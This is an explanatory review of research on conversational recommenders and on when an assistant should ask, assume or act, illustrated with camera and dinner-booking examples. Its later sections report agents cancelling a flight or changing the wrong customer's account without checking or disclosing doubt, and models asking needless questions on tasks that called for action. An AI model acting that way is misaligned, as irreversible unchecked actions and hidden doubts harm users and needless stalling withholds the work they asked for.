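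Removing every item the user has already seen prevents repetition, but McSherry and Aha point out in *The Ins and Outs of Critiquing* that it can eliminate the only product the user would accept after ruling out the cheaper ones. If the old items are kept, some suitable products may be unreachable by any sequence of critiques. Their solution allows the program to repeat an earlier recommendation.

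The most sensible default is to keep a critique as a preference and let a newer one override it when the two conflict. Limits the user stated outright, such as the $500 cap and the 10x zoom, should stay until the user changes them. The assistant also needs to explain what it has done. After "lighter", it could say that nothing under $480 with a 10x zoom weighs less than D, that the first camera is 40 g lighter for $90 more, and that C weighs only 350 g and costs $450 but has a 5x zoom. The buyer then knows why A has appeared again and doesn't have to wonder whether the assistant was listening.

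"Lighter" also shouldn't bring back the 400 g limit, which the buyer has withdrawn. Camera A weighs 520 g, so an assistant that restored the limit would reject the only camera that meets the request. It would relapse because the message seems to support the old constraint.

Recommender systems may also need to stop applying a user's critiques when the search ends. Someone who wants a cheaper camera for a child's birthday may not want cheaper cameras in general. Rana and Bridge's *Navigation-by-Preference* keeps the long-term preferences in a user's profile separate from short-term ones revealed by feedback during a conversation.

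### Asking or recommending

Early critiquing systems made a new recommendation after every piece of feedback. In *Advances and Challenges in Conversational Recommender Systems*, Gao, Lei and colleagues (2021) regard this as a mistake because a system should recommend only when it is confident. Later systems instead used an *ask-or-recommend policy* to decide at each turn whether to ask about a feature or show an item. The usual goal was to make a successful recommendation in as few turns as possible, since users lose patience.

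The Place Advisor asked questions first and named a restaurant only when a few options remained. It also learned from past conversations, so in a sample second conversation with the same person, it no longer asked about parking. Thompson and colleagues found that people needed significantly less time and fewer exchanges with this system than with a version that didn't adapt. But it would need to detect when an old habit no longer applied, such as when someone who usually takes the bus has rented a car.

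Asking the camera buyer about zoom would separate C from the others. Showing A could end the search at once, and if it didn't, the buyer's reaction might reveal a preference that no question had covered. The better choice depends on how much an answer would change the recommendation and how much trouble the question causes.

The best kind of question also seems to change during a conversation. In a study reported in *When and How to Ask* (Xia, Zhang and Wang, July 2026), 328 people read eight scenarios, ranging from vague wishes to specific ones, and chose the system response they would prefer. Early on, most chose questions about attributes, such as "What kinds of movies do you usually enjoy?" Later, more of them preferred to compare particular items. Only 21% thought attribute questions would work in every situation, and 25% thought item comparisons would.

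This fits the camera example. Before seeing any cameras, the buyer can probably name a budget. After seeing A and D, the buyer can answer "Would you pay $90 more to save 40 g?" more easily than "What is your maximum weight?" But the study's participants chose among prepared responses to imagined conversations, so it doesn't show that comparisons led to better purchases.

Xia and colleagues also had people label real conversations about films, and the labellers often disagreed about whether the assistant should ask a question. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.244 for this decision and 0.531 for which kind of question to ask. The researchers settled disagreements by majority vote, so a policy trained on these labels learns a single answer for many turns where the labellers gave different ones.

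### What language models changed

Older critiquing systems needed a list of each item's attributes (Li, Sanner and colleagues, 2020). Researchers then began to represent items and critiques with *embeddings*, lists of numbers learned from data. Large language models let users critique items in their own words, such as "not a big fan of Spike Lee's style". Their training data also covers many films and products, so they can discuss these without a catalogue. However, they don't necessarily make good use of what the user has told them.

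*USB-Rec* (Wen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. A user who enjoyed *Black Hawk Down* asks for similar war films, and the model suggests *Platoon*, *We Were Soldiers* and *Saving Private Ryan*. The user then says they prefer historical stories based on real events and people. The model suggests the same three films again, giving as one reason that the user wanted a courtroom drama, which the user had never mentioned.

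This exchange is weaker evidence than it looks for the paper's claim that the model failed to adapt to feedback. The user hadn't rejected the films and had just asked the model to explain its previous recommendation, which gave it a reason to name them again. The model made a clearer error when it invented a courtroom drama.

The USB-Rec version of the model first suggests two of the same films. When the user asks for something more recent, it suggests *Lone Survivor*, and when the user then asks for a thriller about the hunt for a high-value target, it suggests *Zero Dark Thirty*. To get this behaviour, Wen, Cai and colleagues trained the model on pairs of better and worse replies, chosen with the help of a *user simulator*, a language model that plays the user. Before the trained model answers, it drafts several replies, tries each in a short simulated conversation and picks the one that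 works best.

On ReDial, a public collection of conversations about films, the average rating from a simulated user rose from 1.18 to 1.29 out of 2 when the system combined extra training with drafting and testing replies. Drafting and testing alone raised it to 1.25, and training alone to 1.23. These gains are modest, and the simulated user knew the target film from the start. In the example, its hints nearly described the plot.

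*DREAMS*, a system from September 2026, combines such a search with the kind of preference record that dialogue state trackers used (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Effective Structured Context Modeling for Conversational Recommender Systems*). A language model turns each message into structured entries, so the remark about Spike Lee becomes a dislike attached to "director". The program then explores a tree of possible next moves. It can ask about a director, reflect on a failed recommendation or recommend a film. For each move, it simulates how the conversation might continue, rewarding accepted recommendations and new information and penalizing each extra turn. Once it decides to recommend, it rewrites the preference record as a search query and tries several versions.

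On ReDial, the simulated user accepted a recommendation from DREAMS in 56% of conversations, compared with 44% for the best competing system. The researchers also removed parts of DREAMS to see what each contributed.

| Version of DREAMS | Success rate on ReDial |
|---|---|
| Chat history as free text, with rewritten queries | 34.7% |
| Preference record only | 36.0% |
| Preference record with rewritten queries | 42.7% |
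| Preference record with tree search | 48.7% |
| Preference record with both | 56.0% |

Keeping a record improved the recommendations only a little by itself. Most of the gain came when the program used the record to plan its next step and write the query. Similarly, in the camera example, an assistant with a perfect list of constraints must still decide what to offer when they conflict.

DREAMS chose wrongly between asking and recommending 28.9% of the time on ReDial, against 56.1% for the competitor with the highest success rate. On film conversations from another dataset, OpenDialKG, that competitor erred slightly less often than DREAMS, at 29.1% against 30.4%. DREAMS also did best in a study where 60 people followed preferences assigned by the researchers. All the systems ran on GPT-4o-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are well behind the models of late 2026. A stronger model might need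 less help from the tree search, but the paper doesn't test one.

### The recorded item and the revised wish

Researchers often evaluate recommenders on logs of old conversations by hiding the item that came next and having the system predict it. *Recall@1* is the share of cases in which the system's first choice matches the hidden item, and *Recall@10* is the share in which the hidden item is among its first ten choices.

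Suppose a log contains the camera conversation up to "lighter", after which a shop assistant offered A and the customer bought it. A recommender that guesses A because A sells well gets full marks, even if it ignores every message. One that offers C and explains the loss of zoom gets no marks, although the customer might have preferred C. The log doesn't show which camera the customer would have preferred, because the shop assistant never mentioned C.

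Wen, Cai and colleagues argue that Recall@1 favours older recommenders that have overfitted to the items in a dataset. Their results fit this. On OpenDialKG, an older system, BARCOR, had a higher Recall@1 than GPT-4 (0.312 against 0.277), but the simulated user rated GPT-4 higher (1.33 against 1.22). The simulated user gives full marks for an item it considers better than the recorded one, while recall gives that item no credit. However, the simulated user still judges every suggestion against the recorded item.

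Xia and colleagues found a similar mismatch within a single system. Their recommender, COPE, has separate components for asking questions, recommending and general chat, plus a router that chooses among them. Replacing these with one general component produced the version that was best at finding the recorded film, with Recall@10 rising from 0.314 to 0.335. That version was also the worst at identifying which of two replies people had preferred, as its success rate fell from 60.4% to 52.5%, close to chance. However, removing only the question-asking component raised the success rate from 60.4% to 62.8%, so the results don't show that this component improved the replies.

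Conversations with simulated users avoid some limits of logs, because the user can react to any item. But the simulator may not behave like a person, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the choice of model, the prompt and the predefined list of preferences can all bias the results. In their tests and in USB-Rec's, the simulated user also has a fixed goal, so it reveals details gradually but doesn't change what it is looking for partway through.

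Lee and colleagues come closer to testing a revised preference. Their tasks led people into dead ends where they had to give up a soft preference, and the researchers counted the hard preferences that the final booking didn't meet instead of checking for a recorded favourite. But the hard preferences stayed on screen throughout and never changed. A recommender could score well on all four of these evaluations and still apply the 400 g limit after the buyer had dropped it.

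## Deciding whether to ask, assume or act

At turn 6 of the dinner conversation, the user asks for restaurants in order of distance without saying from where. Even an assistant with a perfect record of the active constraints would have to settle the starting point before sorting the list. If the user is staying at a hotel and working at an office across town, the assistant could ask which one to measure from, or assume one and sort the list.

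| Option | At turn 6 | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | "From your hotel or the office?" | It avoids a wrong guess that would cost more than the question |
| State an assumption and proceed | Sorts from the hotel and says so | The user gets a list at once and can correct it |
| Show alternatives | Gives the order from both places | The user can compare results without describing a preference |
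| Propose relaxing a constraint | "Nobody has a table for six on Saturday. Would Sunday do?" | More detail about the user's wishes wouldn't create a table |
| Answer silently | Sorts from the hotel without comment | Nothing distracts the user when both orders are much the same |

Sometimes the assistant can find the missing information itself, such as by checking the user's calendar for the dinner's starting point. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recommend looking something up when a read-only search can settle it, and asking the user otherwise.

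### What a question is worth

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the user means the hotel and a 0.3 chance that they mean the office. A list in the right order is worth 10 to the user, and one in the wrong order is worth 2 because it still includes suitable restaurants. Sorting by distance from the hotel is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 on average. If the assistant asks and gets a correct answer, the list is worth 10, minus a penalty for the time and patience the question takes. Asking is therefore better if that penalty is less than 2.4.

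Decision theorists call the expected improvement in a decision from learning something the *value of information*. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to assistants with two formulas:

*V*(*b*) = maxₐ Σ *b*(*θ*) *U*(*θ*, *a*)

VoI(*q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) *V*(*b*ᵧ) − *V*(*b*)

Here *θ* is something the user might want, *b*(*θ*) is the probability the assistant assigns to it, and *U*(*θ*, *a*) is how well action *a* would serve a user who wants *θ*. *V*(*b*) is the value of the best action given the current beliefs. Each possible answer *y* to question *q* would change those beliefs to *b*ᵧ. The second formula averages *V*(*b*ᵧ) over the possible answers and subtracts *V*(*b*), the value of acting now. The assistant asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, and acts if no question's value exceeds that burden.

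When a request has two possible readings and the user's answer would be reliable, a question is worth the chance of guessing wrong multiplied by how much worse a wrong guess is than a right one. If the assistant is 95% sure of the hotel, acting is worth 9.6 and a question is worth 0.4. If the user can't cancel the booking and the wrong place would be worth −50 to them, acting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7, so a question is worth up to 3.

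Asking whenever confidence falls below a fixed level would be simpler, but it would treat those last two cases alike, since the assistant is 95% sure in both. If the penalty for asking is 1, the assistant should ask before the booking but not before the list. Dong and colleagues tested their method on flight recommendations, online shopping, and guessing games in which naming the right animal earned 1 point and diagnosing the right disease earned 10. Using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

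An assistant can also go wrong by choosing the question that removes the most uncertainty. Asking "What's the occasion?" might reveal a lot about the dinner without changing how the assistant ranks the restaurants. "Are you walking from the hotel?" reveals less, but the answer might be all the assistant needs to recommend one.

The numbers in these calculations are hard to obtain. Dong and colleagues prompt the language model for its probabilities, but someone still has to decide how to weigh annoying the user with a question against giving them a badly sorted list. Their method also evaluates only one question at a time, so it can undervalue a question that becomes useful only after a follow-up.

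The example above also assumes that the user's answer is always right. If it were right only 90% of the time, asking in the 0.7 case would produce the right order 90% of the time, for an average of 9.2, and the question would be worth 1.6 instead of 2.4. In the 0.95 case the question would be worth nothing, because the hotel would still be more likely after the user answered "the office". A mistaken answer from someone who meant the hotel (0.95 × 0.1) is more probable than a correct answer from someone who meant the office (0.05 × 0.9).

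Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, offer some evidence on unreliable answers. They gave language models planning puzzles with part of a person's goals and the plan the person expected, and asked them to infer the remaining goals. In a second run, the models could first question another model that knew all the goals. On block-stacking puzzles, Gemma 4 26B, a small open model from Google, identified exactly the right goals in 47% of cases after asking, up from 11%. On puzzles about planetary rovers, Qwen 3.5 27B's rate fell from 52% to 37%.

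The model playing the person sometimes gave false answers, such as saying that the incomplete list of goals was complete. After asking questions, both models more often added goals that the person didn't have. With one wording of the task, the share of answers containing such goals rose from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen. The study doesn't establish how much of this increase came from the false answers.

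### Answers that age

A reliable answer can also become wrong later. Suppose the user says that six people are coming, and the number has a 5% chance of changing on each later turn without anyone telling the assistant. After six turns, the chance that it is still six is 0.95⁶, or about 0.74. With the same payoffs of 10 and 2, checking is worth about 0.26 × 8, or 2.1. That is nearly as much as asking was worth when the assistant had only a guess with a 0.7 chance of being right, even though here the user gave a definite answer.

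With these numbers, a question with a penalty of 1 becomes worthwhile after three turns. But asking "Still six?" every three turns would be very annoying, and most of the questions would be wasted because the answer matters only when the assistant uses it. The assistant should wait until it is about to book. If booking for the wrong number carries a penalty of 50, checking at that point is worth about 16, and the answer will still be current when the assistant books.

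This calculation uses a single rate for everything, although a guest's vegetarianism will probably outlast the plan to eat at seven. It assumes that any change makes the old answer wrong and that nothing changes back. It also counts turns, although elapsed time may be what matters. Guests have more time to drop out during a night between two messages than during six messages sent in five minutes. The 5% covers only changes that the user doesn't mention. If users nearly always announce a change, the rate is much lower and an assistant with a good constraint state seldom needs to check.

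### Acting first and taking corrections

The comparison so far treats the first reply as final, but in a chat the user can often correct it by saying "No, from the office". Suppose the assistant sorts from the hotel and says so, and that having to correct it lowers the value to the user by 3. Acting is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 7 = 9.1, so a question is worth asking only if it lowers the value by less than 0.9. Only the users whom the assistant misread have to make a correction, whereas all of them would have to answer a question.

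This depends on the user noticing the assumption. If half of the users with the wrong list never notice, acting is worth about 8.4, and asking a question first could add up to 1.65. The main reason to state an assumption is that users are more likely to notice it. Showing both orders avoids relying on the user to notice. If the extra reading reduces the value by 1 for every user, showing both is worth 9 whichever place the user meant.

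*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that accounts for possible user corrections when deciding whether to ask or act. REVOIR lists several things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question and, where corrections are possible, the user's reaction to a possible action. On household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6% better than an assistant that always asked. On ambiguous factual questions where the user could correct the answer, it often calculated that asking first had no advantage. These tests used simulated users, so the results don't show how often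 people notice that they need to correct something.

People seem to act first and check afterwards when mistakes do little harm. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 conversations in which an "architect" who could see a target structure told a "builder" how to assemble it from coloured blocks. Builders hardly ever asked what an ambiguous phrase referred to. Instead, they placed some blocks and then asked "like that?". When they did ask beforehand, it was usually about something the architect had left out, such as a colour or an orientation. They also interrupted to guess where the instructions were heading, with questions like "Are we repeating the structure?"

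Language models in the builder's position asked more about ambiguous phrases and less about the task than human builders did, and none of the models acted first and then checked. There were 16 ambiguous references to places or objects, such as "the red end" of a row that was red at both ends. Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question about five of them, and the human builders asked about none. The models were instructed to ask whenever something might be unclear, so these counts don't show what they would do by default.

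The human builders sometimes wasted effort by going ahead without asking. When told "now the same thing on the other side", one builder went ahead and had to redo much of the work, while a model asked whether to mirror the blocks. The study didn't measure whether the models' questions would have saved time overall. An assistant writing a draft or sorting a list can reasonably go ahead as the builders did, provided it says what it assumed.

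### Actions the user cannot undo

A user's correction doesn't help once the assistant has deleted a folder or cancelled a flight. Zhao and colleagues propose a stricter rule for such cases. The assistant may act only if each claim that the action depends on meets one of three conditions: the assistant has seen that it is true, the user has confirmed it, or the assistant has told the user that the claim is uncertain while the action can still be undone.

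In one test, the user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, but two reservations match. When the search listed both, 36 older agents cancelled in 20% of runs on average. When it showed one reservation and a count of two, they cancelled in 54%. Three newer models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) opened the second record and never cancelled. But when the search returned only the first match, the newer models had no sign that there was anything to ask about, and they cancelled in 93–100% of runs.

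When Zhao and colleagues made the action reversible, older agents that had been holding back acted more often, but the change didn't make agents disclose their doubts. Of the 12 agents that acted after seeing a count of two, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs.

The assistant also has to ask a question whose answer distinguishes the possibilities. In a simulated shop where two customers shared a name and postcode, two of the newer models made 14 changes to an account after questioning whether it was the right one. None followed an answer that identified the account, and ten followed an answer that couldn't have. For example, either customer would truthfully answer yes to "Are you Yara Müller?" A lookup that returned an account only after the street address matched prevented changes to the wrong account when the customer knew the address and gave it truthfully.

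This rule and the value of information can give different results. If the assistant puts the chance of a second Sophia Silva at one in ten thousand, a value-of-information calculation will usually favor cancelling without checking, while Zhao and colleagues' rule still requires the assistant to look or ask. Their rule works better when the assistant's probabilities are poor, as they will be if a search tool hides the second record. But it adds a search or question in many cases where nothing was wrong, so it makes most sense for actions that do serious and permanent damage.

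### Asking when there is no need

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell that a missing detail doesn't matter. When assigning objects to people, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments or pairing up two groups, a model has to act, ask about a preference, ask which rule the group is using to decide, or propose relaxing a constraint. It should act if one choice is acceptable under every possibility the task leaves open.

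In one group of tasks, four people rank four apartments, with 1 as the best rank. They want the apartment whose worst rank is as good as possible.

| | Apartment 1 | Apartment 2 | Apartment 3 | Apartment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Resident 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Resident 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Resident 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Worst rank | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In a task where a model chooses an apartment based on residents' preferences, Apartment 1 wins when all the preferences are given. Two versions of the task each leave out one comparison by Resident 1. In the first, the model isn't told whether Resident 1 prefers Apartment 1 or Apartment 3. Apartment 1 wins either way, so the model should choose it. In the second, the model isn't told whether Resident 1 prefers Apartment 1 or Apartment 2. The winner depends on the answer, so the model should ask.

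Another version adds a rent cap of 7,000 and a commute limit of 18 minutes, and no apartment meets both. The model should then propose raising either the rent cap to 10,000, which would allow Apartment 3, or the commute limit to 52 minutes, which would allow Apartment 4. Asking the residents for more of their preferences wouldn't help.

GPT-6 Astra made the right kind of decision on 92.57% of 4,320 such tasks, half of which called for action. It got both tasks right in 85.56% of matched pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 were needless interventions on tasks where it should have acted. For Claude Sonnet 5, 468 of 551 errors were of this kind.

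Astra's replies passed every content check only 50.79% of the time, but that figure is a poor measure of its judgement. It correctly chose to relax a constraint in all 720 tasks that required it, but failed the check each time because it didn't put the resulting choice in a field that the instructions hadn't clearly specified. On a subset of the tasks, spelling out the required format raised the share of fully correct replies from 50.79% to 94.40%.

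The more useful result came from asking models to show evidence for their decision, such as the best choice under each possible preference. Together with the clearer format, this raised Astra's score on matched pairs in the subset from 85.74% to 95.19% and Claude's from 74.07% to 88.70%. An assistant could do the same at turn 6 by sorting the restaurants once from the hotel and once from the office, then sending one list without asking if the two agree.

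These tasks ignore how likely each possibility is and how much a question would burden the user. If the two orders differed, Li and colleagues' rule would require the assistant to ask even when it was 95% sure of the hotel and the question was worth only 0.4. Their results therefore show whether models can recognise questions that are unnecessary in the strictest sense, but many of the questions the rule requires would not be worth asking in a real chat.

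The tendency to intervene too often contrasts with how rarely the coding agent in SWE-chat stopped to ask, and with Sikes and Sreedharan's finding that no model asked anything unprompted. The instructions probably explain much of the difference. Li and colleagues listed asking as one of a few options, while Sikes and Sreedharan only told models to name the goals. The effect of reasoning also varied between studies. Madge and colleagues found that models that reason before replying tended to ask more, whereas Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked less as their reasoning effort increased.

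### Training models to ask

A developer can also train a model to ask. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, did this by taking user profiles apart. One profile describes someone who likes action films and silly humour, names three favourite directors, and has little interest in animated musical dramas. A large model sorts these facts from general to specific and writes a question that would reveal each one. The program then deletes the facts one at a time, starting with the most specific:

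1. It removes the remark about animated musicals and pairs the remaining profile with the question "Do you have any interest in animated musical dramas?"
2. It removes the directors and pairs what is left with a question about favourite directors.
3. It continues until the profile is empty, which it pairs with a question about genres.

A smaller model learns from these pairs to ask the question that recovers the next missing fact in an incomplete profile. Starting from an empty profile, it asks about genres and decades first and works towards details like special effects.

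To test the model, the researchers let it ask a user simulator up to ten questions, then compared the profile it assembled with the original. Training raised its ROUGE score, which measures word overlap on a scale of 0 to 1, from 0.40 to 0.68. But training taught the model to complete a profile, not when to ask. It would still ask about directors even if every film it might recommend had the same one. The test ended when the profile was complete or the questions ran out, so the model never had to decide when to stop asking.

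Other methods judge a question by what happens after it. Raters who compare only the next message will often find a list of restaurants more helpful than a question, because the advantage of asking appears a turn or more later. STaR-GATE (2024), CollabLLM (2025) and work by Zhang, Knox and Choi on modelling future conversation turns all train models to ask in ways that improve the assistant's later responses. In the dinner example, a trainer could start one simulated conversation with a question and another with a guess, continue both, and reward the opening that led to the better list.

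Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that such methods typically assign every question the same penalty and end the conversation once the assistant commits to an answer. A model trained this way never learns that it can guess and let the user correct it. It may ask about the hotel and the office even when stating an assumption would be less trouble.

The simulated user also affects what the model learns. If it reveals everything when asked "Can you provide more details?", the model learns to ask vague questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), which describes another way of training models to ask, instructs its simulated user to answer only what was asked, in under 20 words, and to push back on vague questions. Real users fall between these extremes, and some volunteer details the question didn't cover.

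### How questions affect the user's checking

These calculations all treat the effort of answering as the drawback of asking a question. Another possible drawback is the drop in checking that Zheng and colleagues found in their experiment with 180 people.

Half of the participants received a reply straight away, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person saw three replies in three different scenarios. One reply met every constraint and the other two each broke one. The researchers assembled the replies from prepared paragraphs, so a reply could follow the participant's answer and still break a constraint. For example, someone with a one-week deadline who chose to fit the smart lock themselves might get a plan for fitting a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. Where the assistant hadn't asked, the paragraph followed one of the two preferences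 at random.

| | No questions | After questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the reply unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a reply that broke a constraint | 39% | 52% |
| Named the broken constraint when there was one | 38% | 30% |
| Asked for a change to suit a preference | 19% | 11% |
| Average time reading the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied, and saw less need to double-check, although they reported no more trust in the assistant in general. When the error was in a part of the reply that a question had addressed, they accepted 60% of replies and named the broken constraint in 23%. When the error was elsewhere, they accepted 43% and named the constraint in 37%. Answering a question about who would install the lock seems to have made everything about the installation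 feel settled, including the deadline, which the question hadn't mentioned.

A more innocent explanation for part of this is that replies based on a person's answers suited them better, so they had fewer reasons to ask for changes. The drop in preference requests from 19% to 11% is evidence of this. In the group without questions, some people might also have rejected a faulty reply over a preference without noticing the error. The difference in how many people named the broken constraint, 38% against 30%, was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows clearly that people accepted more after answering questions, but leaves some doubt about how many more errors they missed overall. It can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal reply, since the questions produced both.

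Two-thirds of the replies in the experiment were faulty, which should be far more than a good assistant produces. If one reply in ten were faulty and people behaved the same way, then in every 100 replies, questions would lead them to accept about 13 or 14 more correct ones unchanged and about one more faulty one. That is a good trade if a faulty reply means a slightly inconvenient restaurant, but not if the harm from accepting a faulty reply is more than about ten times the benefit of not having to revise a correct one, as it might be with a lease or a non-refundable flight.

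The assistant can identify which parts of its reply it has asked about, so Zheng and colleagues suggest that it recheck those parts. After asking who will install the lock, it should compare the delivery date with the deadline before it answers.

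## Inferring what the user has not said

An assistant can't ask about everything, so it has to guess most of what the user leaves unsaid. The dinner organiser never said that the restaurants should be open on the night, in the same city and able to seat six people together, but would be irritated if the assistant asked.

### Four sources of a guess

| Source | Guess about the dinner | How it could be wrong |
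|---|---|---|
| What the words imply | "One guest is vegetarian" means the kitchen must offer a vegetarian meal | One dish may not be enough |
| Common convention | Dinner means a table at about seven | In Madrid, seven is far too early |
| The user's history | The user asked for quiet places twice last month, so a quiet one would suit | Those dinners were with a relative who isn't coming |
| The model's trained defaults | Each restaurant gets a name in bold and a short description | The user wants to paste the list into a text message |

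The assistant should be more confident in some of these guesses than in others. The need for a vegetarian meal follows directly enough from the user's words to count as an active constraint. The wish for a quiet restaurant is only an unstated preference, and it may not apply to this dinner.

Conventions and trained defaults can be hard to tell apart, because a model also learns conventions in training. The difference may show when the developer releases a new version, which may drop a default such as short descriptions but won't change a convention such as eating dinner in the evening.

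### What models do by default

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet unstated requirements. They collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. The travel requirements included using a friendly tone, mentioning any visa rules, and warning about weather that could disrupt the trip. Some requirements came from developers' existing prompts. A language model proposed the others by brainstorming or by looking for faults in replies from smaller models.

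Each test prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements for its task, and checkers tested the replies against all 20. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini. On average, replies met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often when the prompt left it out. But in 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

The models did best on format, where they met 70.7% of unstated requirements this reliably, compared with 39.9% for content and 32.0% for style. The format figure is based on only five requirements. The models met 22.9% of conditional requirements, such as the weather warnings, this reliably. If anything, that figure overstates their performance, because the researchers told their language-model checkers to pass a conditional requirement whenever it didn't apply.

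Developers' prompts often asked for what the models would have done anyway. Models reliably met 65.2% of the requirements from existing prompts without being told, but only 21.5% of those found by examining faulty replies. Part of this gap comes from how the requirements were selected, since one could enter the second group only if some model had already failed to meet it.

The models' default behavior also changed between versions. The researchers compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. When a prompt left a requirement unstated, an update lowered the rate of meeting it by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice as often as when the prompt stated it. When prompts didn't ask for replies that were easy to skim, GPT-4o's August 2024 version was 48% less likely to produce them than its May version.

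A developer may not notice such a gap for some time. Suppose a requirement matters in 20% of requests, the model fails it in half of those, and the developer spots every failure. Each reply then has a 10% chance of revealing the problem, and the chance of seeing no failure in *n* replies is 0.9ⁿ. The developer would have to read 29 replies to bring that chance below 5%, and repeat the check after each update.

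Stating every requirement does not fully solve the problem, because models meet a smaller share of requirements when the prompt contains many. The models met 98.7% of requirements on average when the prompt stated one. When it stated 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama met 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted, such as describing a program's error handling and keeping the explanation accessible to beginners, but models also dropped requirements that had no obvious conflict. For Llama, an automated search for the best subset to state raised average accuracy by 3.8 percentage points over prompts with 19 requirements and shortened the prompts by more than 40%.

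In a follow-up on health advice and lesson planning, models reliably met only 25.1% of unstated requirements. The results otherwise followed a similar pattern, which also held for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of these models are much less capable than those of late 2026, which may guess more of what developers leave out and handle long lists better.

### When the missing detail changes the question

No default can supply a detail that only the user knows. Wen and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4 and two smaller open models trained for deep research, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch. They took complete research questions from three public test sets and removed the scope, replaced technical terms with vague ones, removed the preferences, or did all three. They graded each answer against what the complete question asked for. The table shows average scores out of 1 on ResearchQA, one of the test sets.

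| Agent | Complete question | Without preferences | Without scope | With vague terms | All three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.33 |

With all three changes, scores fell by 60–65% on ResearchQA and by 26–53% on the other two sets. Wen and colleagues conclude that preferences matter less than scope and terminology. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears, because only 27 of the 500 ResearchQA questions contained a preference to remove.

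The grading also penalises an agent that gives a good answer to the vague question. One original question asked about using inhaled tranexamic acid to control bleeding after a tonsillectomy. The shortened question left out the tonsillectomy and gave no other hint of it. DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The scores therefore show how much a user loses when they leave out a detail and the agent doesn't ask, rather than how well the agent reasons.

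An omission can also be harmless. When the researchers removed "moderate-to-severe" from a question about treating eczema with methotrexate, DR Tulu still covered those cases and kept its perfect score. Doctors are unlikely to use the drug for mild eczema, so mentioning methotrexate already implied the severity.

A user couldn't have told from the citations that an answer had missed the point, even when a report covered the wrong kind of bleeding. On the two test sets with checkable citations, the share of cited documents that supported the text didn't change significantly. That share wasn't high to begin with, at about 50% for DR Tulu and 70% for GPT-5.4.

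Wen and colleagues also checked whether each word in the agents' search queries came from the user's question, an earlier search or a retrieved document. They took words found in none of these as a sign that the model was drawing on its training. When they removed all three kinds of detail from the question, the share of words from the question fell, and in most cases the share found in none of the three sources rose. Some of that shift is automatic, since a shorter question has fewer words to copy. The agents also switched between aspects of a topic more often and narrowed their searches less. They found more new documents but took no larger share of their new search terms from those documents.

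The agents seldom showed signs of noticing that something was missing. The table covers questions with all three changes and gives the range across the three test sets.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption and went on | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

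When only one kind of detail was missing, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in at most 9.5% of runs. In three of four comparisons, answers that stated an assumption lost more marks than answers from agents that noticed nothing missing. Stating the assumption may not have caused the loss, since agents may have noticed the gap mainly when it was large, as Wen and colleagues suggest. The test also ended with the report, so no user could correct a wrong assumption by replying "No, I meant after a tonsillectomy".

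### Preferences from earlier conversations

Many assistants now keep notes on a user between conversations. An assistant could use these to account for the dinner organiser's usual preference for quiet places, but it would have to remember the preference, notice when it has changed and recognise when it doesn't apply.

Models did poorly at all of this in tests from 2025. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) introduced PrefEval, a set of 3,000 questions, each paired with a preference that should affect the answer. By ten turns, models followed the preference less than 10% of the time unless the prompt told them to. Lee and colleagues cite two other tests on which models also did poorly. On PersonaMem, where a user's profile changes over many sessions, leading models recognised the changes with about 50% accuracy. On CUPID, where preferences depend on the context, models inferred them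 with less than 50% precision.

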